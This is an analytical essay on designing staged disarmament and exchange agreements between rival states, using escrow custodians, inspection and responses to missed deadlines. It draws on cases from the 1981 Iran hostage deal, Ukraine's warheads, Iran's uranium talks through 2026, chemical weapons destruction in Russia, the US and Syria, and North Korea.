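The custodian has to be able to look after the asset. Many banks can hold money, but few states can store highly enriched uranium safely, and most of those have nuclear weapons themselves. The custodian should also have something to lose by cheating, such as its reputation as a mediator or its trade with both sides.

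Legal ownership of the material can stay with the original owner or pass to the custodian. An owner that keeps it can claim the material back, which reassures its rival less. If ownership passes to the custodian, the original owner will want payment. In a dispute, possession matters more than legal ownership, because no one can easily force a custodian to return what it holds.

The parties also need to agree on events that trigger release, return or destruction. Each event should be visible to outsiders, and the agreement should state who certifies it and what happens if no certificate arrives. Until the rival has taken its own step, a missing certificate should mean that the asset goes back to its owner. Once the rival has acted, the custodian should destroy the asset or use it up, because otherwise the owner could reclaim its weapons after the rival had done something irreversible.

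A 2010 plan settled nearly all these points on paper. Iran needed fuel for a research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes. Under a proposal from October 2009, it would have sent 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium to Russia and waited about a year for finished fuel. Iranian leaders feared the fuel would never come. In May 2010 Iran, Turkey and Brazil agreed that Turkey would hold the uranium instead. It would remain Iran's property, Iranian and international observers could monitor it, and Turkey would return it on request if the fuel did not arrive. These terms protected Iran well, but the United States and its partners refused because 1,200 kilograms was no longer enough. Iran's stock had grown by roughly 40 per cent since the autumn, so it would have kept much more than under the first proposal, and it had begun enriching to a higher level. The UN Security Council voted for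 new sanctions the following month.

Rivals A and B can guard against a custodian that takes sides by dividing the asset between two holders, or by storing it behind two locks and giving one key to an international body. *Optimistic Fair Exchange with Multiple Arbiters* (2010) explores the digital version, with several arbiters instead of one. Dividing the asset limits how much any one holder can withhold. But if A's friend holds one half and B's friend holds the other, each holder may be willing to return its half to its friend, which is worse for the agreement than one neutral holder.

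An international body can also be the custodian. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, allows it to take surplus nuclear material on deposit. Since 2019 the agency has owned a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which it can sell to members that lose their normal supply. But it has no territory, so it depends on the state that hosts the store.

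### Hostages and money, 1981

The 1981 exchange of frozen Iranian assets for American hostages is a clear example of escrow between hostile states. Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979, and ten days later President Carter froze about $12 billion in Iranian assets. The two governments refused to deal with each other directly, so Algeria carried proposals between them. In the Algiers Accords of 19 January 1981, Iran agreed to free the 52 remaining hostages and the United States agreed to release much of the money.

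Whoever went first would have had nothing left to bargain with. Iran did not trust Washington to pay for hostages who were already home, and Washington would not pay while Iran still held them. The solution had these steps:

- The United States moved $7.955 billion to an account at the Bank of England. Algeria's central bank controlled the account as escrow agent.
- With the money in place, Iran let the hostages leave on an Algerian aircraft on 20 January.
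- Algeria certified that they had left Iran, and the Bank of England paid out. About $3.7 billion repaid bank loans that Iran owed, $1.4 billion stayed in escrow to cover disputed bank claims, and Iran received the remaining $2.9 billion or so.

Many things made this easy. Money does not decay or explode, and a bank can return it in full. The trigger was a plane leaving Iranian territory, which no one could fake or dispute. Tehran trusted Algeria as a fellow revolutionary state, and Washington could accept an account in London. The custodian held the money for only about a day, so it had little time to change its mind.

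The longer-lasting parts of the Accords depended more on Iran's goodwill. The two governments set up a tribunal in The Hague for claims against each other. About $1 billion of Iranian money went into a security account, which could pay successful American claimants without Iran's further cooperation. Iran also promised to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million, but keeping that promise required its cooperation. The balance fell below that level in late 1992, Iran did not restore it, and in 2000 the tribunal found Iran in breach.

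In a 2023 exchange, the custodian kept control of the money after the trade. The United States let $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue move from South Korea to accounts in Qatar, for humanitarian purchases only, and the United States and Iran each freed five prisoners in September. Three weeks later Hamas attacked Israel, and American officials said that Washington and Qatar had agreed not to let Iran use the money for the time being. By then Iran had already released its prisoners. Unlike the cash Iran received in 1981, the money in Qatar could be spent only through payments that others could block.

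### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, meant for distant targets, and at least 2,500 tactical ones on its territory. The officers who could launch the strategic missiles answered to Moscow, which held the codes. Ukraine could guard the weapons and refuse to give them up, but could not readily use them.

Ukraine gave up its tactical warheads first, sending them to Russia by May 1992. President Leonid Kravchuk stopped the rail shipments for some weeks that spring because he wanted proof that Russia was dismantling the warheads, and resumed them after Russia agreed to let Ukrainian observers watch. Ukraine received nothing for the tactical warheads at the time.

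Ukraine's government bargained harder over its strategic warheads than over its tactical ones. On 14 January 1994 Leonid Kravchuk, Boris Yeltsin and Bill Clinton signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. Ukraine would send all its strategic warheads to Russia for dismantling, at least 200 of them within ten months. Over the same period Russia would deliver 100 tonnes of reactor fuel as compensation for the uranium in the warheads. In separate letters, Russia agreed to write off some of Ukraine's energy debts in return for the tactical warheads. The United States advanced Russia $60 million towards the cost of the fuel and promised Ukraine at least $175 million to help with dismantling. Ukraine, the United States, Russia and Britain would settle security assurances once Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a state without nuclear weapons.

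| Date | What Ukraine gave up | What it received | What it could still withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1992 | Its last tactical warheads | Nothing yet (debt relief later) | About 1,900 strategic warheads |
| January to November 1994 | At least 200 strategic warheads | 100 tonnes of reactor fuel | The other strategic warheads, and membership of the NPT |
| 5 December 1994 | The legal right to nuclear weapons | Security assurances, signed in Budapest | Strategic warheads not yet shipped |
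| 1 June 1996 | Its last strategic warheads | Further fuel and dismantling aid | Missiles and bombers without warheads |

The exchange of warheads for fuel was well designed. Each side delivered in instalments over the same months, so if Russia had stopped sending fuel, Ukraine could have stopped sending warheads, as Kravchuk had already shown he would. Russia also could not take the fuel back once Ukraine had loaded it into a reactor. Ukraine had by far the strongest bargaining position before the first shipment and kept most of its leverage through the end of 1994.

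The assurances were a different kind of trade because they had no end date. Russia, the United States and Britain promised in Budapest to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force against it, and to consult if a question arose about these commitments. After June 1996, Ukraine had little left to withhold if one of these promises was broken. Ukraine kept bombers and missile silos for some years, but these were useless as a deterrent without warheads. Around the turn of the century, it gave Russia eleven of the bombers and several hundred cruise missiles to pay off a gas debt. Ukrainian officials have since said that Russia fired some of those missiles at Ukraine.

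Russia took Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. These actions broke the Budapest promises and showed the weakness of exchanging an irreversible act for a promise. They do not show that the schedule was wrong, because no sequence of shipments could have constrained Russia eighteen years after the last one unless Ukraine had kept some warheads indefinitely, which Russia and the United States would not have accepted. No one can know whether keeping warheads would have protected Ukraine. It would have had to take control of the weapons from Moscow and find a way to maintain them, while facing isolation from the West and possibly a Russian attack in the 1990s.

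Ukraine's case is also weak evidence about neutral custodians, because the warheads went to Russia, the rival itself. Russia was the only practical choice, since it had built the weapons and had the plants to dismantle them. The risk that it would return the uranium to military use mattered little, because Russia had far more than it needed. A custodian that could use the asset against its former owner is more dangerous when the asset is scarce, as the newest AI chips in a data centre abroad would be.

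### Iran's uranium, 2015 to 2025

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to shrink its enrichment programme in return for the lifting of sanctions. According to Mint's *Iran-US war*, Iran's stock of enriched uranium was limited to 300 kilograms at 3.67 per cent, counted as uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants use. The percentage is the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium has 0.7 per cent, most power reactors use up to 5, and bombs usually need about 90.

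To get under the limit, Iran shipped more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia on 28 December 2015 and received natural uranium in return. It also removed about two thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and stored them under seal inside the country. Iran had to act first, and the main nuclear sanctions ended only when the IAEA confirmed on 16 January 2016 that the work was complete.

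The next day, the United States sent Iran $400 million in cash, the first part of a $1.7 billion settlement of an old claim at the tribunal set up by the Algiers Accords. American officials later acknowledged withholding the cash until Iran let several American prisoners leave. Cash is about the hardest form of payment to reverse, but neither government had to trust the other for more than a few hours.

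In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and began restoring sanctions. Iran had given Russia title to the uranium in a completed trade, and no clause required Russia to return it if the United States defaulted. But Iran still had its centrifuges and the knowledge to build better ones. After staying within the limits for about a year, it passed the 300-kilogram cap in July 2019, and it began enriching to 60 per cent in April 2021. Without the machines it had kept under seal, the shipment would have left Iran unable to retaliate.

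Sending the uranium out gained time, but it did not protect Iran from the US exit or the United States from Iran rebuilding its stockpile. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. By the agency's measure, about 42 kilograms at that level can yield one bomb after further enrichment, so this was enough for ten.

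### Shipping out, diluting and destroying compared

Uranium cannot be destroyed the way nerve agent can, but a state with a stock like the 440.9 kilograms can dilute it with natural uranium until it is too weak for a bomb, or burn it as reactor fuel. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium and sold it as fuel for American power stations.

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. If a plant turns a mass F of uranium into a product P and waste T, the effort is

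P·V(product) + T·V(waste) − F·V(feed), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

and x is the share of uranium-235. Diluting 440.9 kilograms from 60 to 3.67 per cent takes about 8.4 tonnes of natural uranium and leaves 8.8 tonnes of mixture. To separate it again, a plant needs about 14,200 units. The table gives the time to get the whole stock back at two sizes of plant. The smaller, 5,000 units a year, is about what the 2015 deal let Iran run. The larger is ten times that, closer to Iran's capacity before the bombing.

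| What happens to the uranium | Effort to restore it | Smaller plant | Larger plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed in a store at home | none | hours or days | hours or days |
| Shipped out, and the custodian returns it | none | days or weeks | days or weeks |
| Diluted at home to 20% | 3,400 units | 8 months | 25 days |
| Diluted at home to 3.67% | 14,200 units | 2 years 10 months | 3 to 4 months |
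| Shipped out for good, or burned as fuel | 55,300 units | 11 years | 13 months |

The last row assumes that Iran would start again from natural uranium, though it has other stocks of enriched uranium that it could use as feed. The figures are ideal, since a real plant also needs time to start up and rearrange its machines. Iran could replace a single bomb's worth much sooner. At the smaller plant, this would take about three weeks from the 20 per cent mixture, fourteen weeks from the 3.67 per cent mixture and a year from natural uranium.

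The size of the plant affects how long Iran would need to restore its stock as much as the treatment of the uranium does. Restoring it would take longer if the uranium were diluted to 3.67 per cent and Iran were limited to the smaller plant than if all the uranium were shipped out and the larger plant kept running. An agreement that covers only the stock, whoever holds it, therefore leaves plant size unsettled.

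After a state ships its enriched uranium abroad, how quickly it can restore its stock depends on the holder. If the holder keeps the uranium or uses it up, the owner has to start from scratch. If the holder sides with the owner, the uranium can be back within weeks at its original enrichment. Dilution causes a fairly predictable delay and does not depend on anyone's loyalty, but the owner keeps the mixture and can expel the inspectors, as North Korea did in 2002. Diluting to 3.67 per cent would also leave 8.8 tonnes, at least 29 times the stock that the 2015 deal allowed, so Iran would still have to ship most of this out or turn it into fuel to return to that limit.

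### The talks of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire followed in April. Iran's stock of enriched uranium became one of the hardest points in the talks. In April Trump said Iran had agreed to hand over its "nuclear dust". Iran's foreign ministry denied this the next day and said Iran would not send the uranium anywhere, according to Jurnalul's *Iranul respinge afirmațiile lui Donald Trump privind transferul stocurilor de uraniu îmbogățit*.

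The American position changed in the following weeks. 王's (2026) Xinhua report, *美国对伊朗浓缩铀要求有变*, cites an Iranian source who said in May that Tehran was ready to dilute the stock to 3.7 and 20 per cent but would not send it abroad. At about the same time, Israeli officials said Trump had assured them that any deal would require the uranium's removal. By 9 June, according to *The New York Times*, cited in the same report, Washington had dropped that demand and wanted the uranium diluted in cooperation with the IAEA. Three days later, Sputnik's *Trump Agrees to In-Country Dilution of Iran’s Enriched Uranium* (2026) relayed an Axios report that Trump accepted dilution in Iran as one possible solution.

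Iran's leaders had a reason besides pride to keep the uranium. According to the same *New York Times* report, they believed that sending it away would leave Iran more open to American and Israeli attack. The stock gave them something to bargain with and perhaps made attackers more cautious. Once it was in another country, they would have only a promise that the bombing would not resume. The United States had pulled out of the last nuclear deal and had bombed Iran twice since.

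In a memorandum of understanding due to be signed in Switzerland on 19 June, the United States and Iran settled on diluting Iran's uranium, according to Raufoglu's *US Officials Disclose Details Of Framework Deal With Iran*. The Jerusalem Post's *Regime's uranium to be diluted in Iran, with IAEA supervision, MoU establishes* describes a leaked text under which the uranium would stay in Iran and the IAEA would supervise its dilution. The United States would immediately lift its naval blockade, issue waivers for Iranian oil exports and make frozen funds available. The two sides would have 60 days, which they could extend, to negotiate a final deal, which the UN Security Council would endorse in a binding resolution.

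In 2015 Iran acted first and the sanctions ended afterwards. The 2026 text reversed this order. According to the newspaper, Iran would not have to take any significant step before the money became available. Negotiators put off the details of the nuclear part, so the memorandum did not specify how much Iran had to dilute or by when, and nobody could say when Iran had defaulted. The United States would have been exposed for the whole 60 days, though mostly through concessions it could reverse, such as those involving waivers and the blockade.

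Inspectors had also not verified how much of the stock survived the strikes of 2025 or where it was. Furlong reported in *Veterans Of Iran Talks* that by late June Washington and Tehran were arguing over whether inspectors could verify this. A state that agrees to dilute an unknown quantity can easily keep a hidden reserve.

The agreement collapsed before either problem could matter. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said fighting resumed 15 days after the June agreement, and 24 Chasa's *Водят се разговори за подновяване на преговорите между Иран и САЩ* dates the memorandum's collapse to July. The main dispute was over control of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. By late August, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026), Trump had lost interest in reviving the deal on its original terms and preferred economic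 pressure.

The idea of removing Iran's uranium returned in the autumn. Al-Monitor's *Qatari mediators return to Tehran to push for US-Iran deal, official says* (2026) reported that Qatar gave Iran a draft peace plan on 25 October, which a senior Iranian official called unacceptable. On 29 October the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Russia was ready to take the uranium, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия готова принять отработанный иранский уран, заявил Песков* (2026). Two days later Al Arabiya English published details of a preliminary framework. According to the summary in i24NEWS's *Draft US-Iran framework outlines possible transfer of enriched uranium to 3rd country* (2026), Iran would either send its highly enriched uranium to an agreed third country or lower its enrichment level, and the US would match each Iranian measure with sanctions relief. A separate report in the Arabic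 press named China and Russia as guarantors.

Iran rejected the transfer within days. On 2 November the foreign ministry's spokesman said no when asked whether Iran was ready to send its uranium to a third country and whether the weekend's talks in Qatar had covered it, according to Sputnik's *Iran Says Not Discussing Removal of Highly Enriched Uranium to Third Countries* (2026). Russia's ambassador in Tehran said on 9 November that his country's offer still stood, according to RT's *Россия сохранила предложение вывезти высокообогащённый уран из Ирана* (2026). On 11 November, RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) quoted Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, as saying Iran "will not remove a single atom" and had told Moscow so.

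In an interview later in November, Araghchi said Iran would still negotiate over its 60 per cent uranium as long as the material stayed in the country, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. The United States wanted a clear roadmap and written guarantees that Iran would eliminate the stock and not resume enrichment. Araghchi asked what the point of an agreement was if the other side might violate it two months later. On 1 December a Qatari official said messages were still passing between the parties, but he reported no breakthrough after months of deadlock.

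### Who could hold it

Washington has been uneasy about leaving the uranium with Russia or China, the two countries most often mentioned. Neither needs it for weapons, since both have large stocks of their own, but either might return it to Iran, or threaten to, whenever it wanted something from the United States. Russia is at odds with Washington over Ukraine, and China buys much of Iran's oil. Iran, in turn, worries that an American ally might refuse to return the uranium even if Washington broke its side of the deal. Russia kept its side of the 2015 trade, but that was a sale, so it was never asked to return anything.

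The framework's choice of guarantors blurs the roles of custodian and guarantor. A custodian holds the asset and can act on it directly, while a guarantor only promises to respond if one side defaults, so both sides must also trust that promise. If Russia held the uranium and also guaranteed the deal, it would decide whether to release the uranium, and a government that benefits from the quarrel should not have that power.

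The two sides could narrow the problem by having Iran dilute the uranium under inspection before shipping it to a custodian. A custodian that changed sides could then return only reactor-grade uranium, which Iran would need months or years to enrich to its former level. Iran has refused any transfer so far, but it would give up less by shipping diluted uranium than under the transfer it rejected, and it could receive finished fuel in exchange, as Ukraine did.

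### Moving the money instead

If Iran will not send its uranium abroad, the side offering relief can put that relief in escrow. Iran could dilute the stock in ten batches of about 44 kilograms, each roughly one bomb's worth. A neutral bank would hold the frozen funds in ten portions and release one each time the IAEA certified that a batch had been diluted. The United States would not need to approve the payments and could not stop them. If Iran stopped diluting, it would lose the remaining money. Iran would risk going unpaid for one batch at most, and only if the bank defaulted.

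Equal payments would leave the last batch underpriced. The final 44 kilograms would be enough for a bomb if enriched further, so Iran would give up more with the tenth batch than with the second. The largest payment should therefore come last. The certificates would cover only the uranium that Iran shows to inspectors. The bank would also have to satisfy Iran's government, whose $6 billion stayed locked in Qatar.

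## Checking each step and handling a missed one

An inspector's certificate can release a payment or start the next round of cuts, but it covers only what the inspector has seen. Before each new step, a government has to judge whether its rival has done its part, how far to trust that judgment, and what it can still hold back if the rival has not.

### How sure a state needs to be

The fewer steps remain, the more confident a state needs to be that its rival will comply. In the ten-step plan, A loses 1 if B defaults on the next step and gains 0.4 for every step that both complete. Suppose B will either finish the plan or default at once. With n steps left, A should continue if the chance that B will finish is above 1/(1 + 0.4n). This threshold is 20 per cent with ten steps left, 33 per cent with five, 56 per cent with two and 71 per cent with one. By the last step A has seen B comply nine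 times, but B would have done the same if it planned to cheat only at the end.

A clean inspection is weak evidence of compliance if the inspectors would probably have missed a violation. Suppose A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B has hidden some weapons. If the inspectors would find such weapons 60 per cent of the time and they report nothing, that chance falls to 9 per cent, and a second independent inspection that also finds nothing lowers it to 4 per cent. If they would find the weapons only 20 per cent of the time, one clean report lowers it only to 17 per cent.

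### The baseline declaration

Every later check depends on the baseline declaration, each side's statement of what it holds before reductions begin. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex, a state must also declare any transfers or receipts of chemical weapons since 1946 that exceeded one tonne of a chemical in a year. It must name the other country, which lets inspectors compare the two governments' records. Inspectors visit the stores soon after the declaration, count the contents, and fit seals that would show if anyone removed something during the count.

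Inspection works well for declared weapons. If a state declares 100 shells, inspectors can count them at the storage site, but the count won't reveal whether the state has more elsewhere.

Some governments correct their own omissions. Albania joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1994 but did not acknowledge its 16 tonnes of chemical weapons until 2003. Libya added weapons to its declaration in 2011 and 2012, after its civil war. War can also make a declaration unreliable, as with the Iranian uranium that inspectors have not accounted for since the strikes of 2025. An agreement could therefore allow corrections without penalty in the first year or two, when a few extra weapons matter little.

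### The hidden reserve

Suppose A and B each declare 100 units, and B hides 5 more. Both then destroy their declared stocks at the same pace. The last column shows the largest hidden reserve A could safely overlook if it can accept B having up to a tenth more units than A.

| Declared stock left on each side | What B really has | B's holdings for each unit A has | Reserve A could overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
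| 100 | 105 | 1.05 | 10 |
| 50 | 55 | 1.1 | 5 |
| 20 | 25 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 10 | 15 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | A has none | 0 |

B is ahead by 5 units throughout. This is a small advantage at the start, when A has 100 units. When declared stocks fall to 10, B has 50% more than A, and at the end only B is armed. At the start, inspectors only need to be able to reliably find a reserve of 10 units, but by the time 10 declared units are left, they need to be able to find a single one. Checking therefore has to tighten as stocks shrink, whether the stocks are warheads or AI chips.

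A small reserve is hard to find because it could be in many places. Suppose B has 100 sites where it might hide weapons, and inspectors visit 20 at random. If all 5 units are at one site, the inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of finding them. If B puts one unit at each of five sites, they have a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one. A careful cheat would therefore keep its reserve in one place. Inspectors do better if they can choose sites using intelligence, production records and interviews with former staff.

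A treaty could make deeper cuts depend on wider access for inspectors. While each side has more than 50 weapons, inspectors might only count the declared ones. Between 50 and 20, they would also examine production records and question staff, and below 20 they could visit any site at short notice. The two sides should agree on these rules when they sign, because access becomes harder to grant as stocks fall. A state with 10 weapons left will worry that inspectors may learn where they are, which could allow a rival to destroy them all in one attack.

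### When a default stays hidden

The earlier plans assumed that A would learn of a default before taking its next step. If A finds out later, it keeps destroying weapons in the meantime. In the ten-step plan, if the default happens at the first step, A loses 2 if it takes one more step before finding out, and 3 if it takes two more.

A delay also gives B more reason to cheat. In the fastest safe plan for A and B, each yearly step was a fixed fraction r of the one before. For every unit it should have destroyed, B gains an extra 2 a year by keeping it while A destroys its own. When A finds out and stops, B loses the 4 a year that each later unit would have brought. If A takes k further steps before finding out, and x stands for r times the discount factor of 0.8, the plan restrains B only if

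2(1 + x + … + xᵏ) ≤ 4(xᵏ⁺¹ + xᵏ⁺² + …), which simplifies to xᵏ⁺¹ ≥ 1/3

| When A learns of a default | Confidence A needs to start the ten-step plan | First cut in the fastest safe plan |
|---|---|---|
| Before its next step | 20% | 58% |
| One step later | 33% | 28% |
| Two steps later | 43% | 13% |

If a default stays hidden for one extra year, the largest safe first cut falls by about half. Faster inspection therefore allows faster disarmament, and two governments that want to disarm quickly might gain more from hiring inspectors than from building destruction plants.

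### Russia and the United States miss their deadlines

Open delays are easier to handle than secret defaults. In *From Paper to Reality*, Kelle (2007) describes how Russia missed the Convention's first quota, to destroy 1 per cent of its most dangerous weapons by April 2000. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, the largest stock in the world. In November 1999 it asked for more time, saying that economic difficulties had delayed construction of its destruction plants. The other members asked for a new plan, and over the next few years they moved all of Russia's deadlines.

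| Share destroyed | Original deadline | Russia's revised deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | April 2000 | 2003 |
| 20% | April 2002 | April 2007 |
| 45% | April 2004 | December 2009 |
| 100% | April 2007 | April 2012 |

Russia was on course to meet the revised 20 per cent deadline partly because other members let it count weapons as destroyed after the first stage of treatment. In return, Russia accepted inspection of the second stage.

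The United States had declared about 28,600 tonnes and also fell behind. In December 2006 members extended the final deadline for both countries to 29 April 2012, the latest date the Convention allows. Both had to report every 90 days, and representatives of the OPCW's Executive Council, its smaller governing body, were to visit their destruction plants. The United States had already said it did not expect to finish by 2012.

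By the end of 2011 Russia had destroyed 60 per cent of its stock and the United States 90 per cent, according to an annual report by the OPCW. This left Russia with about 16,000 tonnes and the United States with less than 3,000. Russia therefore held more than five times as much as the United States, up from 1.4 times in 1997.

The Convention allowed no further extension. On 1 December 2011 its members adopted OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), which required Russia, the United States and Libya to finish "in the shortest time possible". Each had to give a planned completion date, report at every regular meeting of the Executive Council and receive annual or biennial visits. The OPCW's director-general would report separately, using what inspectors had seen. Members also accepted that the delay was unrelated to the three countries' commitment to the treaty.

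*The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), by a former negotiator of the treaty, explains why members did not impose sanctions for missed deadlines. They could suspend a state's rights only after the Executive Council had asked it to fix a problem and it had failed to do so in time. The Council had made no such request and did not consider sanctions a viable option. The author could not recall negotiators discussing, in the last stage of the talks, how to treat a state that missed its deadline, perhaps because they thought extensions would be enough. Iran objected that members should have called the delay non-compliance, reported it to the UN and set a firm date.

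Russia finished in September 2017, almost two years after its planned date. The United States destroyed its last declared rocket on 7 July 2023, two months ahead of its planned date. By then eight countries had destroyed 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Iran was right that the 2011 decision let the late countries set their own timetable, but both finished. If other members had responded to the delays by halting their own destruction, more chemical weapons would have remained and Russia would have moved no faster.

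This tolerance was easy to maintain because both countries were late and inspectors could watch them at work. CBW Events, a record of chemical and biological arms control, notes that most governments attributed the delays to technical and economic problems rather than unwillingness.

### Syria's undeclared weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and while the United States was threatening air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships had carried them out of the country by mid-2014, and other states destroyed them. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared.

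Syria had given up all the chemical weapons it declared. But OPCW investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in attacks on the village of Latamneh in March 2017, so it had either kept sarin or made more. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave the Syrian government 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the doubts about its declaration. It did neither, and in April 2021 OPCW members suspended its voting and other rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Votes to Suspend Syria's Rights*. Russia and China voted against.

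Losing its votes did not persuade Syria to reveal anything. Bashar al-Assad's government presumably valued the weapons far more than a vote in The Hague. His opponents had few other sanctions left, since many had already cut off trade and aid over the civil war. In December 2023 Russia was still telling the UN Security Council that Syria had fully met its obligations.

The truth began to emerge only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In May 2026, inspectors working with the new government found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). By then they had resolved only 7 of their 26 questions about Syria's declaration. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW had information on more than 100 others that might have been involved in the programme. Some evidence has gone missing,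 including 75 undeclared cylinders from a site in the Aleppo area.

Almost thirteen years passed between the false declaration and this discovery. A rival that had matched Syria's reductions would have been exposed throughout.

The 2021 suspension was to end once Syria had completed everything on the Council's list. By late May 2026 it had completed nothing on the list, although its new government was opening sites and handing over documents. A suspension that ends only when the whole list is complete gives a cooperative government no credit for completing most of it. Members had anticipated this problem in November 2025, when OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) allowed the Executive Council to restore Syria's rights in view of any progress made, without setting a precedent. The Council restored them on 9 July 2026.

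In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, all of them unfilled. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* calls this the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. In early November a team found what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to SANA, Syria's state news agency. In *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff (2026) that he did not believe a "100-percent accurate declaration" would ever be possible. If a government that wants to reveal everything cannot do so, inspectors elsewhere should not expect certainty. An agreement therefore has to state how much doubt is acceptable at each stage.

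### North Korea's "action for action"

From 2003, China, Japan, North Korea, Russia, South Korea and the United States held talks on ending North Korea's nuclear programme. The talks followed the principle of "action for action", with each concession matched by another. In October 2007 North Korea agreed to disable three plants at Yongbyon and give a "complete and correct" declaration of its nuclear activities by the end of the year. In return, it would receive a million tonnes of heavy fuel oil or the equivalent, and the United States would take it off the list of state sponsors of terrorism.

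North Korea missed both deadlines. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-NK Clash on Nuclear Deadline*, the disablement was late mainly because workers needed months to remove and cool the reactor's spent fuel. North Korea said it had provided the declaration in November, but the United States said it was incomplete. North Korea also complained that the fuel oil was arriving too slowly. It had received about 200,000 tonnes by January 2008, according to the US-Korea Institute (2010), and it often slowed its work to match the deliveries.

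North Korea delivered its nuclear declaration on 26 June 2008, almost six months late. Washington then insisted on an agreement on how to verify it before taking North Korea off the terrorism list. North Korea replied that the October 2007 agreement did not require one at that stage. Both positions were reasonable, since an unverified declaration was of little use to the United States and the negotiators had left verification out of the terms.

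The United States could have removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism as early as 11 August 2008, but did not. A week later North Korea suspended its disablement work, and in September it said it would reprocess its spent fuel, which could yield another 6 to 8 kilograms of plutonium. Pacific Forum's *Deja Vu All Over Again* (2008) reports the charge at the time that Washington was "moving the goal posts". After a bilateral meeting in October, the United States removed North Korea from the list. US officials said that North Korea had agreed orally to let inspectors take samples. North Korea said it was bound only by what it had agreed in writing, which did not include sampling.

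The talks ended in stalemate over sampling on 11 December. By January, North Korea had completed 8 of the 11 disablement steps and received about 60 per cent of the fuel, according to the Arms Control Association's *Six-Party Talks Stall Over Sampling*. Washington wanted to stop the fuel shipments but had just delivered the last of its own. China and Russia meant to continue theirs. Japan had never sent any because of a separate dispute over North Korea's abduction of Japanese citizens. In April 2009 North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in May it tested a nuclear weapon.

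Exchanging fuel for disablement in instalments worked for about a year, and it limited what either side could lose. But the two sides had not agreed in writing what each step required, who would confirm it, or what would happen if one was late, so each treated its own pause as a response to the other's. The order of the steps also hurt the United States, because North Korea could restart its plants but nobody could take back the fuel it had burned.

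### Telling delay from bad faith

A state that falls behind may be having trouble or cheating, and its behaviour offers some clues. One is whether it gives warning. Russia asked for more time almost six months before its first deadline, and the United States warned six years ahead that it would miss the 2012 deadline. Albania told the OPCW two days before its April 2007 deadline that it would be late, reportedly because its incinerator had burned out, and it finished in July. Inspectors can check an explanation like that by examining the incinerator. They can also see whether a state keeps working at the plants it has. Russia raised the share of its stockpile destroyed from 49 to 60 per cent in 2011, while it was negotiating over the missed deadline.

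Refused access, explanations that keep changing and disappearing evidence are worse signs than a missed quota. None of these is conclusive, because a patient cheat could open its plants, report on time and work slowly. Access to a plant also doesn't reveal weapons elsewhere.

A's first response need not depend on B's motive. If B is 7 units behind, A is exposed by 7 units whether B is cheating or its plant has broken down. A can pause at once and use the time to find out why B fell behind.

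### How much to suspend, and for how long

Stopping for good at the first missed step would end many agreements in which nobody had cheated. If an honest state has a one in ten chance of being late at each of ten steps, it has about a 65 per cent chance of being late at least once, which would end the agreement.

If B falls short, A can respond proportionately by holding back the same amount. Suppose each side should have destroyed 50 units and B has destroyed only 43. A cannot restore the last 7 it destroyed, but it can destroy 7 fewer in the next round and make them up when B does. The two then stay roughly level, and B loses nothing permanently by being late.

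More serious problems justify holding back more. The periods in this table are illustrative.

| Situation | What the other side may suspend | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| A state is late but keeps its sites open and gives a new date | An amount equal to the shortfall | Until the state catches up, with an outside review after six months |
| A state refuses access or cannot explain a gap in its declaration | All irreversible steps | 90 days, then an outside finding |
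| Inspectors find undeclared weapons | All irreversible steps, and concessions that can be withdrawn | Until the state has destroyed the weapons and inspectors have checked a new declaration |

A state that reports its own undeclared weapons should fall under the first row, so that states have a reason to report them before inspectors find them. Inspections, seals and data exchanges should continue during every pause, because both sides need them most when they distrust each other.

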